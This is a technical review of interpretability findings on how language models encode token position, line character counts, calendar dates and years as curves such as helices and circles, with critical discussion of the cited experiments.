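These results rule out the simple look-up account for previous-token heads in GPT-2 small. They also weaken the claim that previous-token attention explains the helix. The early heads need only a slope, the mask and a penalty on the current token, and a straight axis also provides a slope. The helix provides a steeper one, which makes it less likely that noise from other content in the position directions changes which token scores highest. Other heads may still attend to tokens a longer fixed distance back, which a slope can't achieve. Yedidia noticed that the blurred table had little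 effect on most heads in the first two layers, but mattered for two heads in the first layer.

### Keeping position apart from content

James Simon's comparison of the spaces that GPT-2's position and token tables occupy suggests how a head can read position from a vector that also contains a word. About 30 directions capture the position table well, while the token table spreads over many more. The main position directions mostly coincide with those in which token vectors vary least. This match is the interesting result, because two random vectors in 768 dimensions would be nearly perpendicular anyway. It is imperfect, since Simon also found a small overlap with the strongest token directions, which he couldn't explain.

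The main position directions use only about 40 of the 768 coordinates, which fits the distinct cluster that Scherlis had seen. Adding the two vectors is therefore nearly the same as storing them side by side. The next layers' weights match this division. The first layer's query and key matrices respond strongly to the top position directions, while the first MLP is largely insensitive to them.

For later layers there is no table to compare, since each layer writes new content. Song and Zhong get around this by averaging over many texts. They write the vector at position $t$ of text $c$ as

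$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean over all texts and positions. The position part $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the mean over texts at position $t$, minus $\mu$, and the context part $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the mean over positions in text $c$, minus $\mu$. The residual is everything else, including most of what is specific to the word at that position. Statisticians use the same split in two-way analysis of variance to separate the effects of two factors.

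Song and Zhong applied this decomposition to GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama-2. The position parts lie close to a low-dimensional space, follow a smooth, often spiral-like curve, and are nearly perpendicular to the context parts. The averaging makes the position parts sum to zero, so their inner products with any context part also sum to zero. Each inner product could still be large, so their small size is a finding about the models. It means a head can read the position curve with little interference from the text's overall subject, though the residual can still interfere.

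A smooth curve is more surprising in BLOOM and Llama-2 than in GPT-2 or BERT, because neither BLOOM nor Llama-2 adds a position vector. BLOOM lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens, and Llama-2 uses RoPE.

### Position in models that use RoPE

RoPE builds the look-back formula into attention. The model splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different rate for each pair. If $R_t$ is the rotation for position $t$, then

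$$(R_s q)^\top(R_t k) = q^\top R_{t-s}\,k,$$

so for a given query and key, position affects the score only through distance. A derivation on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street arrives at a wider family of such schemes by assuming that position acts linearly on queries and keys. Under that assumption, a single square matrix between query and key determines the whole scheme. In RoPE that matrix is a rotation.

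With RoPE, the score is a sum of cosines of distance, as it was for several circles in a position table. But the rotation multiplies the content of the query and key, so the effect of distance can depend on which words are involved. RoPE also typically includes much faster rotations than GPT-2's helix. If the fastest pair turns by one radian per token, a peak at the previous token falls by 46% one token away, compared with 0.05% for the slow circle. A previous-token head in such a model can therefore attend directly to the previous token.

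RoPE rotates queries and keys but not the vectors that attention copies between tokens, so the rotations don't enter the residual stream. Before the first layer, a word has the same vector wherever it occurs, so any position curve in later layers must come from what the layers add to the stream.

Gu and colleagues argue that RoPE discourages such curves. They trained small six-layer models to report the distance between two marked words in a random sequence. In the RoPE model, one first-layer head did almost all the computation for this task, and removing it cut accuracy by about 60%. They also took models that add position vectors at the input and subtracted those vectors at each layer. Without RoPE, this did more damage at every layer than subtracting random vectors of the same length. In a hybrid with both RoPE and position vectors, the extra damage disappeared after layer 2. They conclude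 that RoPE removes position directions from the activations and moves the information into the query and key weights.

The test supports only the narrower claim that later layers of the hybrid no longer depend on the original position vectors. GPT-2's helix changes between the table and layer 2, and the hybrid could similarly have replaced its input vectors with a new curve that the subtraction would miss. The task is also artificial. Song and Zhong's curve for Llama-2 is evidence that the activations of a full-sized RoPE model trained on ordinary text do contain information about position.

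That trace looks quite different from GPT-2's, where the waves of the position table remain visible at every layer. Ning and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 64 book passages of 2,048 tokens each. They scaled the vectors to unit length and averaged them over passages and middle layers. In the leading principal components, the early positions form a long tail that runs into a dense cloud of later positions. The later components have no visible pattern.

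These results don't show whether RoPE causes the tail. The tail could instead form because attention outputs become more alike as a token has more predecessors to attend to. A running average would look roughly like this, because the hundredth token changes it by about a hundredth and the thousandth by about a thousandth, so the points would move quickly at first and then bunch up. The cloud could also hide a fainter curve, since averaging 64 passages reduces the random variation between them only by a factor of about eight.

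Llama's layers do detect at least one absolute position, the start of the text. Ning and colleagues found that nearly any token gets an exceptionally long vector in the middle layers when it comes first. RoPE alone can't reveal that a token is first, but the mask can, because the first token can attend only to itself. Gibson expects that models without a position table, like GPT-2, would benefit from keeping the vectors for position-like quantities, such as the number of the current sentence, at a constant length. The number of characters so far in a line would be another such quantity.

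## Counting characters in a line of text

GPT-2's table gives the model a vector for every token's position in the text, but no such table exists for characters. A model receives its tokens as integers that don't show how many characters each token contains, so if it needs the number of characters in the current line, it has to compute it.

To predict line breaks in fixed-width text, a model has to count the characters in the current line. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, does this. In one of their prompts, lines hold at most 50 characters, and the unfinished last line is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should start a new line.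 If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits. To get both cases right, the model has to count the characters in the line, infer the width from earlier lines, find how many characters remain and compare that with the length of a word it has not yet produced.

For larger tests, Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the line breaks with high probability by the third line.

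### Building the count from token lengths

Haiku's token vectors already contain some information about token length. If one averages the vectors of all tokens with the same number of characters, the averages form a rough circle in the first two principal components and oscillate along the third.

Five attention heads in the first layer turn these lengths into a first estimate of the count. Each head attends to the newline that began the line, then, after a waiting period that differs between heads, spreads its attention over a window of the most recent tokens. One head attends to the newline for about four tokens and then to the previous four to eight. While a head attends to the newline, it writes a small count, roughly its waiting period in tokens times the average token length of about four characters. Once it no longer attends to the newline, the line must be longer than the waiting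 period and the window together, so the head writes a correspondingly larger count. It then adjusts that count according to whether the tokens in its window are longer or shorter than average.

The output of each head moves along a nearly straight line. The heads make their transitions at different points in the text line, so their sum changes direction and traces a curve. Heads in the second layer refine the first layer's estimate. The five first-layer heads alone predict the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads from both layers reach 0.97.

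Gurnee and colleagues also describe a toy construction in which one head would write a straight encoding, a vector whose length is proportional to the count. The architecture therefore allows this encoding, but Haiku learned a different one.

### A curve in six dimensions

A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 (counting from 0) predicts the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, almost exactly the half circle's score. With counts up to 150, this means a typical error of roughly four or five characters. Gurnee and colleagues also trained a classifier with a separate output for each of the 150 counts, and its typical error was 5 characters.

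The encoding's bends appear in a PCA of the 150 average layer-2 vectors, one for each character count. The first six components capture 95% of the variance. The averages form a curve that looks like a helix in the first three components and twists in a more complicated way in the next three.

The researchers first came across parts of this curve after training a separate network to break each of Haiku's vectors down into a few active "features" from a dictionary of 10 million. Ten of these features respond to the character count, each over its own range. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and the next from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. Adding up the active features approximately reproduces the curve, with slight kinks. Dictionaries of other sizes contain features with very similar ranges, so the division is not specific to one dictionary.

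The average vectors for neighbouring counts have high cosine similarity, those for counts further apart have negative similarity, and those for counts further apart still have positive similarity again. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing, after the oscillations that appear around a sharp peak in signal processing.

### Why ripples might help

Their explanation starts from the problem of telling 41 characters from 42, and likewise 141 from 142. As with GPT-2's positions, placing the counts along a straight line would require either very long vectors or steps so small that noise blurs neighbouring counts. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions, and a small error in the estimated count would produce a completely different vector.

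Suppose the character counts sat on a closed loop, and each count's vector should be similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to the rest. This is easy with 150 dimensions, but a curve in only a few dimensions can only approximate it. The best approximation keeps the components that contribute most to the similarities. On a loop, these are sine and cosine waves, starting with the slowest, so the method amounts to truncating a Fourier series.

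With five dimensions, the approximation keeps a constant and two waves. If they have equal weight, two vectors separated by an angle $\theta$ around the loop have similarity

$$s(\theta) = \frac{1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos 2\theta}{5}.$$

This is 1 at $\theta = 0$, falls to zero at 72 degrees, reaches $-0.25$ at about 104 degrees and rises to $0.2$ on the opposite side of the loop, which is the ringing pattern. The second wave also puts neighbouring points 41% further apart than on a plain circle of the same vector length. With a third wave (seven dimensions), they are twice as far apart as on the plain circle. The faster waves, or ripples, therefore increase the resolution without lengthening the vectors, but they use more dimensions and make some distant counts look slightly alike.

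Gurnee and colleagues got the same pattern from a simulation without Fourier analysis. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and let each point attract the six nearest on either side and repel all others. The points settled into a rippled loop, which bent more when the zone of attraction was narrower or there were more dimensions. Haiku's curve changes in a similar way as the count becomes more precise from layer 0 to layer 3. The similarity peaks get narrower and the ringing gets stronger.

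This argument shows that a rippled curve is a good solution to a simplified problem, but not that training produced the ripples for this reason. A competing account, covered in a later section, derives similar waves from the statistics of the training text.

### Comparing the count with the line width

Haiku stores the line width in the vectors of newline tokens. A partly different set of attention heads counts the characters between one newline and the next there. Gurnee and colleagues do not establish how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines.

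Gurnee and colleagues report that certain attention heads, which they call boundary heads, then compare the character count with the line width. The current token's count enters through the query and the width through the newline's key. In the residual stream, the probe directions for a count and for the equal width have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. Inside a boundary head, each count's direction best matches that of a slightly larger width, with a similarity close to 1. The head has rotated one curve onto the other with an offset, so its attention to the newline peaks a few characters before the line is full. A random head from the same layer shows almost no such alignment.

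The calculation is the look-back formula from GPT-2, with the line width in place of an earlier token's position. It requires a single rotation that shifts every count by the same amount. Loops built from sine and cosine waves have such a rotation, although most strongly curved loops do not. Haiku's curve is close to a loop of this kind, since the waves explain at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components.

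One boundary head is not enough to determine how many characters remain, since the first one examined gives similar outputs for 5 and for 17. Haiku uses sets of about three heads with different offsets, and each head's output varies most over a different range of remaining characters. Each output is nearly one-dimensional, but their sum is a curve in two dimensions, with evenly spaced points for the different numbers of remaining characters.

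With a straight encoding of the character count, as with one of token position, constants in the queries and keys would let a head's attention to the newline rise steadily as the line filled up. But the attention couldn't peak at a chosen distance from the end of the line, as it does in the boundary heads. Gurnee and colleagues go a little too far when they argue that a straight encoding couldn't support the comparison of count with width. Their reasoning is that the head would multiply the two, and the product keeps rising without a natural threshold.

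### The decision to break the line

About 90% of the way through its layers, the model represents the number of remaining characters and the length of the next token in nearly perpendicular subspaces, with only moderate curvature. The range is small, about 1 to 15 characters, so there is less need for extra bends. Because the two vectors add, a single flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. In the simplest version, each quantity has a straight axis, and subtracting one coordinate from the other shows whether the word fits.

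Gurnee and colleagues tested such a boundary on real text, using three dimensions. The boundary scored an actual line break higher than a non-break in 91% of random pairs (an AUC of 0.91). Some of the errors come from uncertainty in Haiku's prediction of the next word. The test also simplifies the task by labelling each case with the true next token, and it doesn't show how the model handles words made of several tokens.

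Haiku compares the character count with the line width through a strongly curved encoding, then makes the final decision in a space where the encodings are much straighter and a weighted sum is enough.

### Changing the count inside the model

To check that Haiku uses the curve's subspace, Gurnee and colleagues erased its leading principal directions at one early layer. Prediction got much worse only where the next token was a newline. In a finer test on the aluminum prompt, they subtracted the average vector for the true count of 42 and added the average for another count, at three early layers and the last two tokens. Making this change only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to alter the line-break decision. Similar changes to the two-dimensional curve for remaining characters also altered it.

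The mechanism also suggested a way to disrupt the model's predictions. In records of code changes, the characters "@@" can mark a place where a line count should begin, and some of the counting heads attend to them as if they were a newline. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt drew these heads' attention away from the real newline and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character insertions tested had a moderate effect. The few that severely disrupted the prediction mostly looked like code or delimiters, and the disruption correlated with how much the insertions diverted the heads' attention.

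These interventions show that the subspace matters, but they don't separate the effect of the curve's bends from that of its straight part. Replacing the average for 42 with the average for 30 moves the vector along the curve and also changes a linear probe's output. The weights of the boundary heads, which rotate the curve, are better evidence that Haiku uses the bends.

### Other models that count

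Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found much the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. When this model writes a sentence of a requested length, three heads in layer 18 track how much of that length remains. The model also infers lengths from context, so after two random strings of equal length, it predicts that a third will end at the same point. When the researchers replaced the vectors at the ends of the first two strings with vectors from a prompt with shorter strings, the model predicted a shorter third string.

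In these three heads, the target lengths and the current positions lie on similar curves with visible ringing. Equal values line up in two of the heads, while in the third, early positions line up with longer targets. The replication uses a different developer's model and different tasks, but it isn't fully independent, because two of its three researchers also worked on the Haiku study.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) made a broader comparison. It wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters per line and looked for the character count in several model families. The table shows how often the models predicted a line break in the right place, and where a linear probe for the count worked best.

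| Model | Breaks predicted | Best layer | Probe $R^2$ | Variance in top 3 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (all sizes) | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (all sizes) | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

The stronger models again have smooth curves on which the counts appear in order. But their probe scores are lower than Haiku's, the best layer is never one of the first two, and the clearest helix is confined to the first three components, with little of the extra twist in the next three. Size doesn't explain which models succeed, since the largest GPT-2 predicts 20% of the breaks and the much smaller Pythia-410m predicts 64%. T-Tech suspects that the training data matter more. Probe scores also don't closely match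 how well a model predicts breaks, since Gemma-3-4B scores only 0.49 but comes from a family that predicts them well.

"Helix" is also a loose term here, because the curves in Llama, Qwen and Gemma-2 make slightly less than one turn. The first two components would take about 155 characters to complete a turn, and the texts had lines of at most 150. T-Tech notes that the period matches the line length, so it may depend on the range of counts tested and not be a fixed scale in the models.

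Results for other quantities are mixed. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* examined bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. The models represented quantities as one-dimensional curves with Haiku-like features when they could compute them locally from token identity. Quantities that required combining information across positions had higher-dimensional or incoherent representations. Counting characters also requires combining information across positions, so Haiku's curve may be less typical than it looks.

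### Training Llama towards an ideal helix

If a model computes with the helix, making the helix cleaner should improve the model's line breaks. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. At layer 5, the top three components account for 96.8% of the variance of the average count vectors. Two of them rotate and the third rises almost steadily. Erasing these three directions raised the average error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while erasing three random directions barely changed it.

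As an ideal version of the curve, they used

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi v}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi v}{T},\ \frac{v}{T}\right)$$

for a count $v$, with $T = 155$. They read each of the three coordinates with its own linear probe and measured how much of the variance in these readings the ideal helix explains. For counts from 20 to 150, the $R^2$ is 0.69. This is a score over individual tokens, so the missing 0.31 includes scatter among tokens with the same count as well as any error in the shape.

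The fit rules out a purely straight encoding, because no linear probe could read a full cosine wave from one. But the probes were fitted to produce a helix, so finding one in their output doesn't show that the model's main directions form the same shape. When Todd and colleagues extended the range to 300 characters, the $R^2$ fell to 0.18, because the curve doesn't make a second turn in these three dimensions.

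They then trained small additions to Llama's weights on text with lines of up to 150 characters. One version was trained on ordinary next-token prediction. Another was trained only to move the average vector for each count towards its point on the ideal helix and to reduce the scatter around that average, with no feedback on the model's output. They also tried other targets for comparison. The errors below are averages over line widths up to 300 characters.

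| Training target | Average error (characters) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.5 |
| Correct next tokens | 4.6 |
| Ideal helix | 7.3 |
| The count itself, read by one linear probe | 7.9 |
| Circle only | 8.2 |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 8.4 |
| Ideal helix in three random dimensions | 10.6 |
| Ideal helix in the top three principal components | 13.2 |

Training towards the helix removes 6.2 characters of error, which is impressive for a method that never checks the model's predictions. It has a small cost, as scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests fell by about three points. But training towards a straight line removes 5.1 characters, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on the helical target. (The straight target constrains only one direction and leaves the model free to keep its bends elsewhere.)

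The next experiment seems to weaken the case for the helix further. Todd and colleagues ran the original model and replaced only its three helix coordinates at layer 5 with those from a trained model. The error fell from 13.5 to 12.9, whether the coordinates came from the model trained on the helix or the one trained on next tokens. This was about a tenth of the helix-trained model's improvement. Replacing the 64 directions in which the helix-trained model's vectors differed most from the original's didn't help, and replacing 1,024 of the 4,096 dimensions recovered only 68% of the gain.

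So a clean helix in these coordinates isn't enough to improve line breaks, and the training must have changed something else that matters. It may have improved the model's estimate of the line width, though Todd and colleagues didn't test this. The original model's error is 32.9 characters when only one to three lines precede the current one, much higher than its overall average. The current line is no harder to count in that situation, but there is less evidence about the width.

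The three probe coordinates also don't seem to contain the variable the model uses. Erasing them had little effect on lines within the training range, whereas erasing the top three principal components did severe damage. But forcing an ideal helix onto those principal components barely helped, as the last row of the table shows. Training towards an enlarged version of the model's own curve in the same components brought the error down to 7.8. Llama appears to depend on its own curve in those components, which resembles a helix over one turn but isn't interchangeable with one. This is compatible with the Haiku interventions, which moved the model between its own average vectors and never replaced its curve with an ideal shape.

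## Weekdays, months and dates: quantities that wrap around

Token positions and character counts have a first and a last value, so a straight line would put them in the right order. Calendar dates wrap around from one year to the next, so 31 December is one day from 1 January, but a line running from January to December would put them furthest apart. If a model gives neighbouring dates similar vectors, as Modell and colleagues assume in their argument, the dates have to form a closed loop.

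### One weighted sum for the day of the year

Suppose the dates lie evenly on a circle, with $t$ running from 0 at the start of January to 1 at the end of December:

$$(\cos 2\pi t,\ \sin 2\pi t)$$

The best linear probe for $t$ is then

$$\hat t = \frac12 - \frac1\pi \sin 2\pi t.$$

The prediction has an $R^2$ of 0.61, as it would for any full circle, which for dates means a typical error of 66 days. It is exactly right around 14 March, 2 July and 20 October, and between March and October it is never off by more than 40 days. It fails badly in winter, when New Year's Day, for example, gets the same prediction as 2 July. Every prediction falls between 8 March and 26 October. The predictions are in the right order from early April to the start of October and run backwards for the rest of the year.

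A more complicated loop doesn't fix the worst of this. If the vectors for 31 December and 1 January are nearly the same, any weighted sum gives them nearly the same value, so the two errors must add up to about a year. Faster waves in the loop only squeeze the errors into a shorter stretch of the calendar. With a second wave $R^2$ can reach 0.76, and with ten waves 0.94, but New Year's Day is still half a year out. (Counting the days from 1 July would move the failure to midsummer, so its location depends on the labels and not on the model.)

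One probe can predict $\cos 2\pi t$ and another $\sin 2\pi t$, since both are exact weighted sums on a circle, and the angle these two values define gives the date. A single weighted sum can therefore accurately measure how close a date is to the turn of the year, or how close it is to spring or autumn, but it can't recover the date itself.

### Finding circles in a dictionary

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues looked for such shapes without choosing the quantities in advance. They used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild each vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, as the network trained on Haiku's vectors does. On artificial data, they found that an autoencoder with more entries than it needs spreads them around a circle and uses only some of them for any one point. Neighbouring entries point in similar directions,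 so grouping the dictionary by cosine similarity should put the entries for one circle together. They then rebuilt the model's vectors using only one group at a time and ran PCA on the result.

For GPT-2 small, the researchers sorted about 25,000 entries into 1,000 groups and looked at roughly half of the groups. Weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a ring in the right order. For Mistral 7B, a larger open model, they looked at about 2,000 of 2,700 groups. Weekdays and months formed rings again, but they found nothing else as clear. Mistral's rings also have some extra points in sensible places, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

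The ring usually appears in the second and third principal components. The first component measures the feature's strength, which also sets the ring's radius, so the whole shape is closer to a cone. This shape fits Olah's add-and-scale definition of a linear representation.

The weekdays and months also form only approximate circles. When Modell and colleagues scaled Mistral's vectors to length 1 and plotted three components, both sets formed bent loops that rose and fell along the third component and looked circular when viewed along it.

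### Testing whether a feature splits

A two-dimensional plot may show two separate features rather than one that needs both dimensions. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the space splits it into features that are statistically independent or that never occur together. They would count latitude and longitude as two features, because they treat the two coordinates as independent. Two breeds of dog are an example of features that never occur together but can still fill a plane.

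Real data never satisfy such conditions exactly, so they measure how close a feature comes. The separability index is

$$S = \min_\theta I(a;b),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two coordinates after rotating the plane by $\theta$, and $I$ is their mutual information, the number of bits that one coordinate reveals about the other. A value near zero means that some rotation makes the coordinates independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit inside one narrow band across the plane. A high value suggests that the feature often has nothing to contribute in some direction, as happens when two separate features take turns. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

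For GPT-2's weekdays, Engels and colleagues report a separability index of 0.95 bits and a mixture index of 0.475. Typical groups score worse on both. The mixture index means that nearly half the points fit in a narrow band, which is possible on a ring because the weekdays sit in seven tight clusters. A band along one side of the heptagon contains two clusters, which would hold 29% of the points if all weekdays were equally common.

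Combining the two measures into a ranking of all 1,000 groups put weekdays 9th, years 15th and months 28th. Another way of combining them dropped months to 105th. The measures are useful for finding candidates, but a high rank is weak evidence by itself. They also depend only on how the points are distributed, so they can't show whether the model uses the ring.

### Swapping one weekday for another

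To test that, Engels and colleagues gave models calendar arithmetic, with 49 weekday prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 month prompts such as "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 of them correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 has both rings but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about what guessing would achieve.

A circle suits this task because adding days is a rotation. Adding four days to Friday rotates it four sevenths of a turn, to Tuesday. On a line, the model would also have to detect that the result is past the end of the week and subtract seven.

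The intervention changes the vector at the weekday's token in one layer. Engels and colleagues first reduced the vectors to five principal components and fitted two linear probes for the sine and cosine of the weekday's angle. They then set these two coordinates to the position of a different weekday and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all prompts. If the model now gives the answer for the new weekday, those two coordinates were enough to determine its answer. They repeated this for every other starting weekday or month, 294 times for weekdays and 1,584 times for months, and measured the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one.

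In the early layers, this worked almost as well as transplanting the whole vector from a prompt about the other weekday. It usually worked better than transplanting all five principal components and leaving the rest of the vector unchanged, presumably because the rest still contained traces of the old weekday. The effect fades around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the weekday to the last token of the prompt.

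At layer 8 of Mistral, the average score difference after the swap was −2.58. Engels and colleagues also fitted the circle inside the plane they had found with the sparse autoencoder, and got −2.01. The autoencoder was trained on general text, so Mistral seems to do calendar arithmetic with the same circle it uses elsewhere. The autoencoder's plane also worked better across layers. At layer 6 it gave −2.32, whereas the probes fitted to the arithmetic prompts at layer 8 had no useful effect there.

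The swaps show that the plane matters, but not that the circle does, because seven points could be swapped in any arrangement. At layer 5 of Mistral, Engels and colleagues also placed the vector at 100 angles and at distances from zero to twice the circle's radius, and recorded the model's answer each time. They conclude that the angle encodes the weekday. The space between weekdays is also meaningful, since the vectors for "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" shift towards Sunday and Tuesday respectively.

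In the published lists of wrong answers, 13 of Mistral's 18 wrong weekdays are exactly one day too early, and 18 of its 19 wrong months are off by one, including several that give December instead of January. A rotation that falls slightly short would produce such errors, but so would counting the starting day as day one. Of Llama's 20 wrong weekdays, 18 are Tuesday or Thursday, whatever the correct answer, which looks more like a bias towards those two days.

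The answer also seems to lie on a circle. Engels and colleagues took Mistral's last-token activations at layer 25 and subtracted whatever the starting weekday or the duration could explain separately. The remainder formed a clear ring ordered by the answer. Without this subtraction, the circle isn't visible in the leading principal components. The MLP layers appear to compute the answer. How they do so is still unknown, but Engels and colleagues suspect a method based on sines and cosines, like those found in small networks trained on modular arithmetic.

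### Scoring a shape chosen in advance

Engels and colleagues fitted a circle because they had already seen one. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, offer a way to compare it with other shapes. Supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS) has four steps:

1. Choose a shape and write down how far apart any two values would be on it. For dates scaled to run from 0 to 1, with a gap of $\delta$ between two of them, the distance is $\delta$ on a line, $2\sin(\pi\delta/2)$ on a half circle and $2\sin(\pi\min(\delta, 1-\delta))$ on a circle.
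2. Find a set of points with those distances. Classical multi-dimensional scaling does this from the table of distances alone.
3. Fit a linear projection $W$ from the model's vectors to those points by ridge regression.
4. Project vectors held out of the fitting, and compare their distances with the intended ones.

The mismatch, called stress, is

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\left(\|Wx_i - Wx_j\| - d_{ij}\right)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2},$$

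where $x_i$ is a held-out vector and $d_{ij}$ the intended distance. Tiblias and colleagues report $-\log S$, so higher is better, and a projection that put every point in the same place would score 0. The third step is just a linear probe with up to three outputs. What SMDS adds is a common score for all the shapes.

They tried seven shapes: a line, a half circle, logarithmic versions of both, a circle, a variant of the circle for discrete values, and a set of equally distant clusters. They also applied the method to years and cities, which later sections cover.

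### A circle for dates

The date prompts describe three people in sentences like "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January" and then ask who did it first. The label is the correct person's date. A variant uses the same kind of sentences but asks who did it in a given season, and its labels are the four seasons. The table shows the scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Shape | Who was first? | Who did it in this season? |
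|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2.210 | 5.981 |
| Half circle | 2.035 | 6.288 |
| Line | 1.733 | 6.128 |
| Equally distant clusters | 0.459 | 6.421 |

The circle does best on the first question. If the logarithm is natural, the circle's distances are typically off by about 33%, compared with 36% for the half circle and 42% for the line. The circle also came first in all seven models that Tiblias and colleagues compared by bootstrapping (refitting on resampled data), but its lead over the half circle was only 0.07 to 0.23. Ordinary cross-validation couldn't separate the circle from the runners-up, so they ran 500 bootstrap rounds, which can make even a small difference statistically clear.

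The score may also favor circles over lines even when the data has no such structure. As a control, Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the labels, which should remove any real pattern. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still scored about 1.0 for a circle, 0.72 for a half circle and 0.52 for a logarithmic line. These figures come from different tasks, so the comparison is indirect, but there is a geometric reason to expect this ordering. Distances between points on a circle vary less around their average than distances on a line, so the distances between randomly scattered points match a circle's more closely.

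Times of day show how this could mislead. The circle ranks first in every model, but shuffling the labels lowers its score by only 0.22 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 0.07 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. A circle can therefore rank first even when there is almost no structure to fit. Dates are a much stronger case, since shuffling lowers the circle's score by between 0.93 and 2.08 in the three models tested. Still, I don't think the circle's lead of 0.175 is enough to establish that dates form a closed loop.

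Modell and colleagues provide better support. They ran plain PCA on OpenAI's text embeddings of the 365 dates of the year and found a bent loop without specifying any shape.

Each shape also gets its own projection, so a good score for one doesn't rule out another. Take a helix that makes a single turn over the year:

$$(\cos 2\pi t,\ \sin 2\pi t,\ t)$$

Projecting a helix onto its first two coordinates gives a perfect circle, and projecting it onto the third gives a perfect line, so both fits would have zero stress. The helix isn't among the seven candidate shapes, so it could never be selected.

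The real vectors seem to contain more than a plain circle, either extra bends or a direction that separates January from December. If the dates were evenly spread on a plain circle, the best weighted sum for $t$ would give the line a score of about 1.4 at most, even without noise. The line scores 1.733 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and more than 1.4 in the other six models. A linear probe for the day of the year should therefore do better than 0.61 on these vectors.

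### When the question asks about a season

The clusters score highest for the season question. Tiblias and colleagues conclude that the model adapts its representation of dates to the task, keeping a circle for ordering and forming groups for classification.

The scores in the second column don't distinguish the shapes well. Four tight groups of points can be projected onto almost any arrangement of four points, so every shape in the table fits. Tiblias and colleagues note that the scores can't identify a shape at all when there are only two groups, as in a variant about warm and cold months.

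A more serious problem is that the question includes the name of the season. One prompt ends "The only person that moved the lawn in fall is", and the correct person's date is in the fall by design. The vectors at the last token could form four groups because one of four season names appears just before it, even if the model has not used the dates. The results across models fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it have the highest cluster scores, but according to Tiblias and colleagues only the instruction-tuned Llama models answered these tasks better than chance. Asking who acted in the same season as Anna would be a better test, because the model would have to work out the season from a date.

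The circle more likely reflects how the model represents dates in general than an adaptation to this question. Finding the earliest of three dates requires only their order, which a line could represent.

### Adding noise to the fitted directions

Tiblias and colleagues also tested whether a model's accuracy depends on the directions that SMDS finds. They added random noise within the fitted subspace to the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, at the last token of each date. Accuracy fell steadily as the noise grew, even when the subspace had only two dimensions. The same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The noise also disrupted the shape at later tokens, although a rough version of it remained. Noise in later layers did less damage, possibly because the information had already spread to other tokens.

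This is good evidence that a few directions at the date's token carry information the model needs, but not that the dates form a circle, because noise in those directions would blur the dates whatever shape they formed. The weekday experiments give more specific evidence for a circle, since moving the vector to a chosen point on it changed the answer to match.

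## Years: a timeline read from an arc

Years don't wrap around as calendar dates do, so a straight line could keep them in order. The main evidence that language models use one comes from *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, in which Gurnee and Tegmark used linear probes to recover the dates of people, songs and news events from the Llama-2 models. The clearest evidence of a curve comes from years written as numbers, such as "1907". A model can work out a number's value from its digits, but it has to recall when a song came out, so it may represent the two kinds of year with different shapes.

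### Dating people, songs and headlines

Gurnee and Tegmark built three datasets of places and three of dates. The dates were the death years of historical figures from 1000 BC to AD 2000, the release dates of songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and the publication dates of *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020. They ran each name or headline through the model, saved the residual stream at its last token after every layer, and fitted a ridge probe for each layer. They kept all works by one artist or author on the same side of the split between training and test data, so that the probe could not date a song from the singer's identity alone.

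The pattern was similar for all six datasets. $R^2$ rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and larger models scored higher. Six Pythia models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, did much worse than the Llama-2 models. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that this is because Pythia was trained on much less text, 300 billion tokens compared with 2 trillion.

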